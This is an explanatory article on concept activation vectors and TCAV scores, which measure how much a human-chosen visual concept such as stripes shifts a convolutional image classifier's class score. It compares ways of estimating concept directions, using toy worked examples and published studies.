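# Measuring how much a visual concept shifts a convolutional network's output

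## Layers, activations and concept directions in an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. For a photograph of a zebra, a good classifier gives "zebra" the highest score. The stripes could have raised that score, but so could the grass behind the animal, its outline or a photographer's watermark in the corner. It is hard to tell how much the stripes contributed, because the program holds only numbers and none of them is labelled "stripes".

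Measuring a concept's effect matters most where a classifier can be right for the wrong reasons. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, cite a finding that surgical markings on the skin raised a certified network's melanoma scores and lowered its specificity (the share of harmless lesions that it correctly passes) from 84.1% to 45.8%. A doctor who relies on such a network would want to know how much the markings change its output. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) reports roughly this kind of measurement for a photograph of an ox that a network labelled "dalmatian", where the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score. To calculate such a figure, one first has to find "spotted" among the network's internal numbers.

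### From pixels to a class score

Much of this work concerns convolutional neural networks, which process a picture in layers. The first layer receives the pixels as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A filter is a small block of weights, for example five by five, that slides across these grids. At each position, the layer multiplies the numbers under the filter by its weights and writes the sum of the products into a new grid. The weights stay the same at every position, so a filter responds to one local pattern, such as an edge or a patch of orange, wherever it occurs in the picture.

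Each of a layer's many filters produces one grid, called a channel. The network then applies a simple nonlinear function to the channels, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the next layer applies its own filters to the result. Pooling layers in between shrink the grids by keeping only the average or maximum of each small neighbourhood. With every step, a single number depends on a larger region of the photograph, so later layers can respond to larger and more complex patterns.

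At the end, many networks average each channel over all its positions, a step with the name global average pooling. The last layer then takes a weighted sum of these averages for each class and adds a constant. The result is the logit, the network's raw score for a class before conversion to a probability. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) sets this out for a final block of $C$ channels on a grid of $N$ positions. If $u_i$ is the list of $C$ numbers at position $i$, then

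$$\bar{u} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i, \qquad \text{logit}_k = w_k \cdot \bar{u} + b_k,$$

where $w_k$ holds the weights for class $k$ and $b_k$ is the constant. Averages and weighted sums can trade places, so the logit also equals the average of the scores that the last layer would give to each position on its own.

### Cutting the network at a layer

To look for stripes inside the network, one picks a layer $l$ and cuts there. The first part, $f_l$, turns an image $x$ into the numbers that layer $l$ produces for it. This list of numbers is the activation of the image at that layer. If the list has $m$ entries, it marks a point in a space of $m$ dimensions, and a whole collection of images becomes a cloud of such points. The second part is the tail, $h_{l,k}$, which runs from the chosen layer to the logit of class $k$. Together they give back the original network:

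$$\text{logit}_k(x) = h_{l,k}(f_l(x)).$$

The cut changes nothing in how the network computes, and it can fall at any layer. As Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, point out, the two parts need not match what engineers usually call the feature extractor and the classifier. (The letters vary from paper to paper, and some authors use $h$ for the first part and $g$ for the tail.)

### What a pixel heatmap leaves open

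The older and more familiar tool, the saliency map, involves no such cut. It is a heatmap of how strongly the logit responds to each pixel, with bright patches over the pixels that matter. It shows where the evidence is in the image, but not which property counted as evidence.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that estimates age from faces. The network placed three faces in the groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60, and all three heatmaps highlighted the region around the eyes. The paper's own method, which follows individual channels, linked the youngest estimate to large irises and the oldest to heavy wrinkles, a difference the heatmaps did not show. In another example, the heatmap for a woodpecker centred on the black eye and red stripe of its head, but did not show whether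 the colour of these marks, their shape or both were decisive. Errors are even harder to diagnose from heatmaps. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) shows an astronaut on the moon whom a network classified as a "shovel". The heatmap did not explain the mistake, while an analysis by concepts suggested that the network had responded to dirt and to something like the ski trousers of people who clear snow.

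There is also evidence that people read heatmaps badly. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. In some training sets the caption always matched the object, and in others a random word replaced it with a set probability. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, which showed roughly whether each network depended on the object or the caption. Fifty people recruited online saw pictures with their heatmaps and rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. Their ratings identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment covered only two kinds of heatmap and two of the networks.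 But the task should have suited heatmaps rather well, because the caption sat at the bottom of the picture and location could in principle have distinguished it from the object. Even a perfect heatmap could not separate the stripes on a coat from its colour, because both occupy the same pixels.

### Defining a concept by examples

Kim and colleagues proposed framing the question in terms of concepts that the user chooses. The user defines a concept by collecting images that show it, called a concept set, rather than by describing it in words. For "striped", the set might contain photographs of striped shirts, awnings and wallpaper. The concept need not be one of the network's classes, and the images need not come from its training data. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from a search engine. Many later studies use Broden, a collection of labelled textures, colours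 and objects. Its concepts have about 50 examples each on average, according to Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*.

The following basic steps turn the concept set into a direction in the activation space of layer $l$.

1. Collect a second set of images for comparison, usually random photographs.
2. Pass both sets through $f_l$ and record their activations. The network itself stays as it is.
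3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two clouds of points. It consists of a vector $v$ and a constant $b$ such that $v \cdot a + b$ is positive for the activation $a$ of a concept image and negative for that of a comparison image.
4. Keep $v$, pointing towards the concept images, and usually scale it to length 1.

The vector $v$ is the concept activation vector, or CAV. Geometrically, the classifier places a flat boundary between the two clouds, and the CAV stands at right angles to it. A step along the CAV is therefore the shortest way to make an activation look more like those of the concept set, by the classifier's own measure. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, write the fit as a minimisation,

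$$\min_{v,\,b}\; \sum_{j} L\big(y_j,\; v \cdot f_l(x_j) + b\big),$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for a concept image and 0 for a comparison image, and the loss $L$ is large when the classifier gets image $j$ wrong. The choice of $L$ and of the comparison images affects the vector, and there are ways to find a direction without any classifier. For a concept that comes as a measurement there is a regression instead: *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (2019) takes the area of cell nuclei and looks for the direction in which the nuclei grow.

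Kim and colleagues warn that this procedure produces a CAV even from a randomly chosen set of images. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) uses 60 concept images and 60 random ones, while the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a standard network, gives 100,352 numbers per image. With 120 points in so many dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate any 60 from the other 60, so perfect accuracy on the images used for fitting means almost nothing. Accuracy on images kept out of the fit is more informative. Rahman and colleagues, for instance, hold out a quarter of each set. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) puts typical accuracies at 80–95%, but in its own test on skin lesions, clinical concepts set against random images reached only 50–65%. Chance is 50%, so there is little reason to think a vector from the bottom of that range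 represents its concept.

### Flattening and pooling

The recipe requires each activation to be a single list of numbers, but a convolutional layer produces a grid of positions with many channels at each position. There are two common ways to turn this grid into a list.

Kim and colleagues flatten the block into a single list of numbers. A grid of width $w$ and height $h$ with $c$ channels becomes a list of length $m = w \times h \times c$. The 100,352 numbers of ResNet-50 come from 7 × 7 positions with 2,048 channels each. The alternative is to average each channel over its positions, which leaves one number per channel, or 2,048 for ResNet-50.

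Suppose a layer has a single channel that responds to stripes, on a two-by-two grid of positions. An image with stripes in the top left corner gives the activations (4, 0, 0, 0), and one with stripes in the bottom right gives (0, 0, 0, 4). Flattening keeps these as two different points, while average pooling reduces both to the number 1. A CAV fitted to flattened activations can therefore represent "stripes on the left" when the user meant stripes in general. Nicolson and colleagues deliberately produced this effect with concept sets whose stripes were all on one side, and the weights of the resulting CAVs were concentrated in that part of the grid. When the stripe positions were spread evenly over the concept set, the weights were also spread evenly on average.

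Pooling removes this accident, along with any information about position that the channels themselves do not carry. Losing that information is probably acceptable for stripes, but less clearly so for a concept partly defined by position, such as the dark corners of a skin photograph. Moving along a pooled CAV is equivalent to adding the same vector at every position in the original block. Rahman and colleagues pool, whereas Captum, a software library with a ready-made version of the method, flattens by default. Two studies can therefore report CAVs for the same concept at the same layer that were fitted in different spaces.

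### A network small enough to work by hand

Consider a toy network whose chosen layer produces just three numbers, $(a_1, a_2, a_3)$. They stand for stripes, grass and a watermark. The tail computes the logit for "zebra" as

$$h(a) = 2a_1 + \max(0,\, a_2 - 1) + 0 \cdot a_3.$$

Each unit of stripes adds 2 to the logit. Grass affects the logit only above a threshold of 1, which crudely represents the nonlinear layers between an intermediate layer and the output of a real network. The watermark has no effect on the logit.

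| Image | Stripes $a_1$ | Grass $a_2$ | Watermark $a_3$ | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 |

Suppose the striped images in a concept set all have $a_1 = 1$, the comparison images all have $a_1 = 0$, and the two sets are alike in grass and watermark. The boundary then falls at $a_1 = 0.5$, and the CAV for stripes is (1, 0, 0). A suitable set of watermarked images gives (0, 0, 1) by the same procedure. Schmalwasser and colleagues review evidence that, in real layers, single units often respond to several unrelated things and a concept tends to lie along a mixture of many units. This is why the method fits a direction instead of picking one channel.

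### Encoded in the layer, or used by the output

In the toy network, a linear classifier can separate watermarked images from clean ones without error. Yet erasing the watermark from $x_1$ would lower $a_3$ from 3 to 0 and leave the logit at 2. Whether a classifier can detect a concept is a separate question from whether the concept affects the network's output, and the two are easy to confuse.

The first is whether the layer encodes the concept, that is, how well one can read the concept off the activations. A linear classifier's accuracy on held-out images is evidence of this. A classifier trained for this purpose is often called a probe, and CAV training includes one. But the procedure uses only $f_l$, so replacing the tail with one for a different set of classes would leave every CAV at layer $l$ unchanged. In *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) repeat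 a related warning from the literature on probes that, because the probe is trained separately from the network, the network need not use the features that the probe picks up.

The second question is how much the output changes when the activation moves along the concept direction. This is the concept's output relevance, and it depends on the tail. Kim and colleagues measure it with the derivative of the logit along the CAV, and summarise a class by the share of its images for which that derivative is positive (the TCAV score). Output relevance can differ between images even in the toy network. A little more grass raises the logit for $x_2$ but doesn't change it for $x_1$, which stays below the threshold.

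A measurement of output relevance also depends on the answer to the first question. The tail responds to movement in many directions, including arbitrary ones that represent no concept. If the logit rises along a vector labeled "stripes", the result is about stripes only to the extent that the vector represents them.

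## Choosing the direction that stands for a concept

Different methods can compute different vectors for "stripes" from the same activations, even with the same pair of image sets. These vectors sometimes nearly coincide, but they can also differ so much that stripes appear to raise a logit along one vector and lower it along another.

### Vectors from a classifier

Most studies take the vector from a linear support vector machine (SVM), as Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, point out. Let $a_j$ be the activation of image $j$, and let the label $t_j$ be 1 for a concept image and −1 for a comparison image. The SVM minimises

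$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \max\big(0,\; 1 - t_j (v \cdot a_j + b)\big) + \lambda \lVert v \rVert^2.$$

An image adds nothing to the sum once it lies far enough on the correct side of the boundary, so the images near the boundary or on the wrong side of it determine the direction of $v$. Logistic regression replaces the maximum with $\log(1 + e^{-t_j(v \cdot a_j + b)})$, so every image has some influence, though the borderline ones still have the most. Either way, the CAV is the vector perpendicular to the boundary.

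In a large layer, the data may not determine which normal to choose. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted logistic regressions for 148 object concepts in a late block of ResNet-50, with 50 images in each set. Each regression separated its training images perfectly. Without the penalty $\lambda \lVert v \rVert^2$, a longer $v$ then always gives a lower loss, so no finite $v$ minimises it, and different optimisation algorithms can reach different directions.

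### Vectors from averages

A simpler option is to subtract the mean activation of the comparison images from that of the concept images:

$$v = \mu_c - \mu_r.$$

Wenkmann and Garreau credit this version to Martin's master's thesis, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019). Martin compared ways of making CAVs and judged this one best for consistent scores.

FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, starts from the mean of all the images together and points towards the mean of the concept images. This sounds different but gives the same direction. With $n_c$ concept images and $n_r$ comparison images,

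$$\mu_c - \mu_{\text{all}} = \frac{n_r}{n_c + n_r}\,(\mu_c - \mu_r),$$

and the factor in front disappears when one scales the vector to length 1. The calculation needs no optimisation, and on average it ran 46 times as fast as fitting an SVM.

Pahde and colleagues arrive at the same place from a regression. A classifier predicts the label from the activations. Their Pattern-CAV reverses this and predicts the activations from the label, one channel at a time. Aslam and colleagues call it SignalCAV and define it, for a set $X$ of activations $a$ with labels $t$, as

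$$v_{\text{sig}} = \frac{1}{\sigma_t^2\,|X|}\sum_{(a,t)\in X} (a - \bar a)(t - \bar t),$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar t$ are the means and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the labels. Each entry is a covariance divided by a variance, which is the slope of the line that best predicts that channel from the label. If the labels are 0 and 1, the slope is simply the difference between the two group means. FastCAV, Pattern-CAV and SignalCAV are thus three names for one direction as long as the concept is either present or absent.

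### Rival concepts and measured concepts

Any of these estimators can also compare two concepts. A relative CAV replaces the random photographs with examples of a second concept, such as dots, so that the vector points from dotted to striped. Features the two sets share, perhaps the look of printed fabric, tend to cancel. This comparison introduces some ambiguity, because a logit that rises along the vector may respond to more stripes or to fewer dots. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) uses a related design that compares each concept with the union of all the others. In a melanoma classifier, Nicolson and colleagues found that the comparison set could substantially change what a CAV meant.

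The regression concept vector (RCV) for a measured concept comes from a least-squares fit. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* used 300 patches of breast tissue with annotated outlines of the cell nuclei. From the outlines, its authors calculated the average area, elongation and texture of the nuclei in each patch. They then flattened the activations and solved

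$$\min_{v}\; \sum_{j} \big(c_j - v \cdot a_j\big)^2,$$

where $c_j$ is the measurement for patch $j$. The quality of the fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in $c_j$ that the regression captures, which also enters the paper's Br score. Most of the measures were already readable in early layers. The Euler number, which counts pieces minus holes, gave such unstable fits that the authors suspected its vectors were random directions. As with classifier accuracy, $R^2$ on the fitted patches means little when a layer produces more numbers than there are patches.

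Like a classifier, an RCV predicts the concept from the activations. The covariance formula above also works for a continuous measurement $t$, so it can be used to predict the activations from the measurement instead. Pahde and colleagues leave concepts with labels other than yes or no to future work.

### Detecting a concept and adding it

The direction of prediction matters because the best vector for detecting a concept can differ from the vector along which activations shift when the concept appears. For example, suppose a layer has two channels. Stripes add 1 to the first channel and nothing to the second, while brighter light adds equally to both. The concept set and the comparison set each contain four images, at the same four levels of brightness.

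| Brightness | Plain image | Striped image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 2) | (3, 2) |
| 3 | (3, 3) | (4, 3) |

The first channel alone detects stripes poorly. A value of 2 may come from a striped image in dim light or a plain one in brighter light, and no threshold classifies more than five of the eight images correctly. Subtracting the second channel from the first removes the brightness, leaving 0 for every plain image and 1 for every striped one. An SVM that must separate the sets without error therefore has the normal (1, −1), or (0.71, −0.71) when scaled to length 1. Stripes don't change the second channel, which gets a negative weight only because it helps cancel the brightness in the first.

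The difference of means is (2.5, 1.5) − (1.5, 1.5) = (1, 0), which is exactly how the activation changes when stripes appear. The next table shows the effect on the output measured with each vector.

| Logit | Change when stripes appear | Change per unit step along (1, 0) | Change per unit step along (0.71, −0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | +1 | +1 | +0.71 |
| $a_1 + 2a_2$ | +1 | +1 | −0.71 |
| $a_2$ | 0 | 0 | −0.71 |

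The classifier's normal gives the wrong sign for every image with the second logit, and shows an effect with the third logit where there is none. These errors occur even though the classifier separates the images perfectly.

Fisher's linear discriminant gives the general relation between the two vectors, and Schmalwasser and colleagues use it to connect FastCAV with the SVM. Its normal is $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_c - \mu_r)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations within the two sets. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary for reasons other than the concept. The result points in the same direction as the difference of means if this variation is equally strong in every direction, which is a strong assumption for a real layer.

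The difference of means has a weakness too, since it is only right if the two sets are alike in everything except the concept, or if their other differences balance out. If the striped photographs were also one unit brighter than the plain ones, the difference of means would become (2, 1), and the third logit would seem to rise with stripes. The SVM's normal would still be (1, −1).

### How far the vectors diverge in real networks

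Pahde and colleagues tested the vectors in trained networks using concepts that they could add and remove. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a set of skin photographs, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays from one age group, and generated cartoon birds whose class depended on a single body part. They made versions of each image with and without the concept. The difference between the activations for the two versions gave the true direction for that image, and the cosine of the angle between this direction and a CAV measured how well they aligned (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle).

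The Pattern-CAV was closer to the true direction than the SVM's normal at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets, but the SVM was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. These results match the two-channel example, even though nobody arranged the noise in these networks by hand.

The choice of direction also affected conclusions about the output. Each class of birds had one defining part and all other parts were random, so a classifier had to use the defining part. Pahde and colleagues therefore expected TCAV scores far from 0.5, the value they associate with no influence. The Pattern-CAV gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks tested, while the classifier-based CAVs did so only in ResNet18. However, this measure ignores the sign of the influence, so a score of 0 for the defining part would count as perfect too, which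 makes the evidence weaker than it looks.

In another experiment, Pahde and colleagues retrained networks to rely less on an unwanted concept by penalizing the derivative of the output along the concept's CAV. This should work well only if the vector represents the concept correctly. In VGG16, the share of a pixel heatmap that fell on the timestamp dropped from 0.62 to 0.26 with the Pattern-CAV, and to 0.54 with the best of four classifier-based vectors. In ResNet18, the choice of vector made almost no difference to this share, which dropped from 0.30 to 0.28 with the Pattern-CAV and to 0.29 with the best classifier-based vector.

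Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues find less of a gap, reporting a surprisingly high average cosine between the two kinds of vector in their ResNet-50 layer. A likely reason is that there were few images for so large a space. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that a high proportion of the images become support vectors in such layers, so the SVM draws on most of both sets instead of a few borderline cases. That would bring its normal closer to a difference of means. Aslam and colleagues generally recommend SignalCAV but advise an SVM for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, where the SVM's scores agreed better between layers. They suspect that the difference of means finds a poorer direction there.

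Pahde and colleagues recommend the classifier's normal for tasks that depend on detecting the concept. For measuring an effect on the output, the case for the covariance-based vector is stronger if the image sets are well matched.

### Keeping two vectors for one concept

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, keep both vectors and give each its own job. They work with the activation $x_p$ at a single position $p$ of the grid, and start from the model

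$$x_p = \alpha_p\, s + \beta_p\, d.$$

Here $s$ is the encoding direction, along which the concept enters the activation, and $\alpha_p$ is the amount of the concept. The distractor $d$ represents everything unrelated to the concept, and its amount $\beta_p$ does not depend on the concept. To recover $\alpha_p$, we need a decoding direction $w$ with $w \cdot d = 0$ and $w \cdot s = 1$, so that $w \cdot x_p = \alpha_p$. In the two-channel case, $s$ is (1, 0), $d$ is (1, 1) and $w$ is (1, −1).

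Once $w$ is known, its readings $z_p = w \cdot x_p$ can take the place of labels in the covariance formula:

$$\hat{s} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}[x_p, z_p]}{\operatorname{var}[z_p]}.$$

For the eight images above, this again gives (1, 0). Doumanoglou and colleagues use the decoding direction to locate a concept in a picture, and the encoding direction to test how the output responds when there is more or less of that concept. Multiplying the concept's decoded value at each position by its effect on a class gives a map of how much the concept contributes to that class at each position, so the map requires both vectors.

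The method learns the pairs without concept sets. It groups activations that point in similar directions and names the groups afterwards. It recovered the true pairs in synthetic tests with known answers, and on real networks it often scored substantially better on interpretability measures than standard ways of splitting activations into components. The model assumes that concepts combine linearly and that the distractor is independent of the concept, but the second assumption often fails for photographs.

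### Other concepts in the same vector

Zebras stand on grass, and men with beards often wear neckties. A vector fitted to such images can carry both concepts under one label, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. By their definition, the CAV $v_1$ of one concept is entangled with a second concept if

$$a^{+} \cdot v_1 > a^{-} \cdot v_1$$

for every activation $a^{+}$ of an image with the second concept and every activation $a^{-}$ of an image without it. If a CAV for "striped" meets this condition for "red", an effect measured along it mixes stripes and redness in unknown proportions. A single exception among the images would break so strict a condition, so they also compare the CAVs of different concepts by their cosines. To know which concepts should be related, they built a dataset called Elements, made of small shapes whose colour, brightness, size, texture and place they could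 set independently or tie together. In their melanoma example, entanglement made the results uninterpretable.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a probe can detect a concept that is absent from its training images. For instance, they trained one probe to recognise horses and ran it on pictures without horses until it had wrongly flagged 50 of them. They then trained a second probe to distinguish those 50 from other pictures without horses. Over the 148 concepts, the first probes averaged 81% on held-out images and the second 74%. The average cosine between the two probes' vectors for the same concept was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

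Visualisations suggested that the probe for "car" partly responded to roads and vegetation. Some of the overlap may be less of a problem, since a cow mistaken for a horse has legs and a coat, which are arguably part of what a horse looks like. Even so, the experiment shows that a vector can reach 81% accuracy while relying heavily on something other than the concept.

A flattened vector can also encode position, as with the one-sided stripes. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV spatially dependent if images with the concept in one place always score higher along it than images with the concept in another. Researchers can use this deliberately, by fitting separate vectors for stripes on the left and on the right and testing whether position affects a class score, but the dependence is more often accidental. Many of the flattened probes for "building" that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues examined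 responded to the upper corners of the picture, possibly because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. Pooled probes did this much less.

### Forcing the vectors apart

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, try to remove entanglement after the network is trained. They start from Pattern-CAVs for the 40 attributes of CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Attributes that often occur together, such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones", have very similar vectors. The method stacks the $n$ vectors as the rows of a matrix $C$ and adjusts them all at once to minimise

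$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\, \lVert C C^{\top} - I \rVert_F^2.$$

The first term is the original Pattern-CAV loss. The matrix $CC^{\top}$ contains the cosine between each pair of vectors, and $I$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the second term penalises every pair that is not at right angles. An optional weight concentrates the penalty on chosen pairs.

After 300 rounds of adjustment, the vectors were almost exactly at right angles to one another and detected the attributes only slightly less well on average, though "pale skin" became easier to detect and "young" harder. For VGG16 on CelebA, values of $\alpha$ between 0.0001 and 1 gave good results for both the angles and detection, while much larger values produced vectors that no longer represented their concepts well.

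In a more demanding test, Erogullari and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair after putting a timestamp on 40% of the blond faces and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half of the pictures with a timestamp and 10% of those without, so the two marks were correlated. To stop the network from relying on the timestamp, they subtracted the timestamp direction from the activations. With the original direction, accuracy improved slightly on pictures that all had a timestamp but dropped significantly on clean ones. With the adjusted direction, the network did well on both.

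This is good evidence that the method can isolate a concept for removal. For measuring influence, making concept directions orthogonal is a questionable goal, because two concepts may shift a layer's activations in overlapping directions. In the two-channel example, stripes move activations along (1, 0) and brightness moves them along (1, 1), at an angle of 45 degrees. Removing the brightness component from the stripe direction leaves (0.5, −0.5), which is the classifier's normal and produces all the errors in the table of logits. Detection scores don't show this problem, because that vector is the best detector available.

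### When one direction is not enough

Every vector so far relies on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a single direction for all images. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that there is no particular reason for a network to arrange concepts this way. Their example is a classifier for tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose the four classes occupy the corners of a square, with tigers and zebras diagonally opposite. A straight line can separate any one class from the other three, so the network can still classify the animals, but no straight line can separate the two striped animals from the other two.

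They therefore replace the direction with a region. A classifier with a curved boundary compares each new activation with the examples in both sets, giving nearer examples more weight, and places it inside the region if it is closer overall to the concept examples. The region may consist of several separate clusters, such as one for tigers and one for zebras. With 200 images in each set, this classifier was substantially more accurate on new images than a linear one, especially in the last layers.

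Because the region has no single normal to follow, Crabbé and van der Schaar also replace the TCAV score with TCAR, the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the region. They compared both scores with the true share of images in each class that show the concept. The correlation was 0.86 for TCAR and 0.52 for TCAV on a set of 200 bird species, and 1.00 and 0.60 on handwritten digits. This comparison favours TCAR, because TCAV is meant to measure how the output responds to a concept, not how common the concept is. TCAR does not use the tail of the network, so it describes whether the layer encodes a concept, not whether the concept matters to the output.

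Pfau and colleagues measured how well a single direction can represent a concept. They changed only the concept in each image $x_i$ to get $x_i'$, and made the difference in activations, $f_l(x_i) - f_l(x_i')$, the $i$-th row of a matrix $D_l$. If the change moved every activation along the same line, all rows would be multiples of one vector and the matrix would have rank one. A singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into simple parts, gives the closest rank-one matrix, whose rows lie along the best single direction for the concept. This direction is more useful as a benchmark than as a practical tool, because one can rarely change only one concept in an image.

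The test used two Inception-v3 networks. One classified pictures of clothes with artificial textures, and the other classified lymph node tissue, where the concept was a small change in contrast. The table shows how accurately the rank-one matrix reproduced $D_l$ at four layers, from early to late.

| Layer | Texture of clothes | Contrast of tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Conv2d 3b | 24% | 50% |
| Mixed 5c | 40% | 37% |
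| Mixed 6d | 40% | 80% |
| Mixed 7b | 44% | 84% |

The formula printed in the paper gives the error of the approximation, but the text describes high values as good. The text's interpretation fits the other results better, since concept scores from Pfau and colleagues' own method also matched real changes to the images more closely for contrast than for texture. If high values are good, one direction describes a change in contrast quite well in the later layers and a change in texture poorly in every layer. A rank-one matrix already lets each image move a different distance along that direction, even backward. The low values for texture therefore mean that the activations of different images move in different directions, which a better estimator of a single vector could not fix.

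## Sensitivity: the derivative of a class score along a concept direction

Suppose a researcher has settled on a vector $v$ for stripes at layer $l$ and scaled it to length 1. To see how the zebra logit responds to stripes in one photograph $x$, the researcher can add a small multiple of $v$ to the activation $f_l(x)$ and run the tail of the network on the result. Dividing the change in the logit by the length of the step gives a rate of change. Kim and colleagues let the step shrink towards zero and call the limit the conceptual sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$:

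$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon}.$$

In practice nobody needs to take the steps. Over a very short distance a smooth tail is almost linear, so each number $a_i$ in the activation $a = f_l(x)$ adds its own share of the change:

$$h_{l,k}(a + \epsilon v) \approx h_{l,k}(a) + \epsilon \sum_i \frac{\partial h_{l,k}}{\partial a_i}\, v_i.$$

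Subtracting $h_{l,k}(a)$ and dividing by $\epsilon$ leaves only the sum, and the approximation becomes exact in the limit. The sum is a dot product:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v.$$

The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ gives the rate at which the logit changes with each number in the layer. One backward pass through the tail computes the whole gradient, and each concept at that layer then takes only one dot product. Kim and colleagues use a unit vector because doubling the length of $v$ would double the sensitivity, though its sign would stay the same.

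### The TCAV score

Conceptual sensitivity belongs to one image. To describe a whole class, Kim and colleagues take the set $X_k$ of images with label $k$ and calculate the share whose sensitivity is positive:

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of images in } X_k \text{ with positive sensitivity}}{\text{number of images in } X_k}.$$

TCAV stands for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. In the toy network, the zebra logit is $2a_1 + \max(0, a_2 - 1)$, where $a_1$ represents stripes, $a_2$ grass and $a_3$ a watermark. The image $x_1$ has 0.5 units of grass, below the threshold of 1, so the logit's gradient there is (2, 0, 0). The image $x_2$ has 2 units, above the threshold, so the gradient is (2, 1, 0).

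| Concept | Vector $v$ | Sensitivity at $x_1$ | Sensitivity at $x_2$ | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Grass | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Watermark | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking looks sensible, but the scores contain much less information than the sensitivities. If the weight of the stripes were 0.002 instead of 2, their score would still be 1, twice that of grass, even though the grass in $x_2$ adds a full point to the logit. Kim and colleagues note that the score uses only the sign of each sensitivity and that a different measure could include its size. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) explain in *Best of both worlds* that the score counts signs because nobody knows the scale of the derivatives in advance, so there is no obvious threshold for calling one large.

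A tutorial for Captum shows that the share of positive signs can stay the same while the magnitude changes. It tests "striped" on 50 zebra photographs at three layers of the network GoogLeNet, using a variant that averages the gradient along a path instead of taking it at one point. At one layer, the share of positive signs was 1.00 with either of two sets of random comparison images, but the magnitude was 2.20 with one set and 1.08 with the other.

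A score of 0 is also ambiguous. If the toy layer had a fourth number, for spots, and each unit of spots lowered the zebra logit by 2, the sensitivity to spots would be −2 on both images and the score would be 0. The watermark also scores 0, though it has no effect on the logit. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, point out this flaw in the definition. It doesn't fit the usual reading of the score, in which 1 means a positive influence, 0 a negative one and 0.5 none.

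Reading a TCAV score of 0.5 as no influence makes more sense for vectors fitted to a finite number of images, because such vectors are never exactly right. Suppose the fitted watermark vector is (0.01, 0, 1) instead of (0, 0, 1). The trace of stripes makes the sensitivity 0.02 on both images, and the TCAV score jumps from 0 to 1. With (−0.01, 0, 1) it drops back to 0. If errors in the two directions are equally likely, the average over many fits is 0.5, although no single fit gives that value. Wenkmann and Garreau found a related instability in real networks. As they added random comparison images, the sensitivities stabilized but the TCAV score often did not, which they attribute largely to images with sensitivities near zero, whose signs keep flipping. Significance tests and smoothed versions of the score are attempts to deal with this. An average of 0.5 still doesn't prove that a concept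 has no influence, since grass scores 0.5 by raising the logit of one image in two.

The grass example also shows that a derivative can miss an effect that a finite step would reveal. At $x_1$ the sensitivity to grass is 0, yet one more unit of grass would raise $a_2$ from 0.5 to 1.5 and the logit from 2 to 2.5. The derivative misses this increase because it describes the tail only at the image's current activations, and the effect begins only at the threshold.

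### Stripes, fire engines and dumbbells

Kim and colleagues calculated TCAV scores for two widely used classifiers of everyday photographs, at every layer of GoogLeNet and at the last three layers of Inception V3. Many of the concept vectors were relative, contrasting "striped" with other textures and "red" with other colours. The scores identified stripes as important for zebras, red for fire engines and Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

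These results agree with common sense, which rules out a method that returns nonsense but doesn't establish that the method is accurate, because nobody knew beforehand how much either network relied on stripes. A low score for stripes could have meant that the method was at fault or that the network recognised zebras by their outline. A high score could also be wrong, matching what people expect of a zebra while the network depends mainly on something else.

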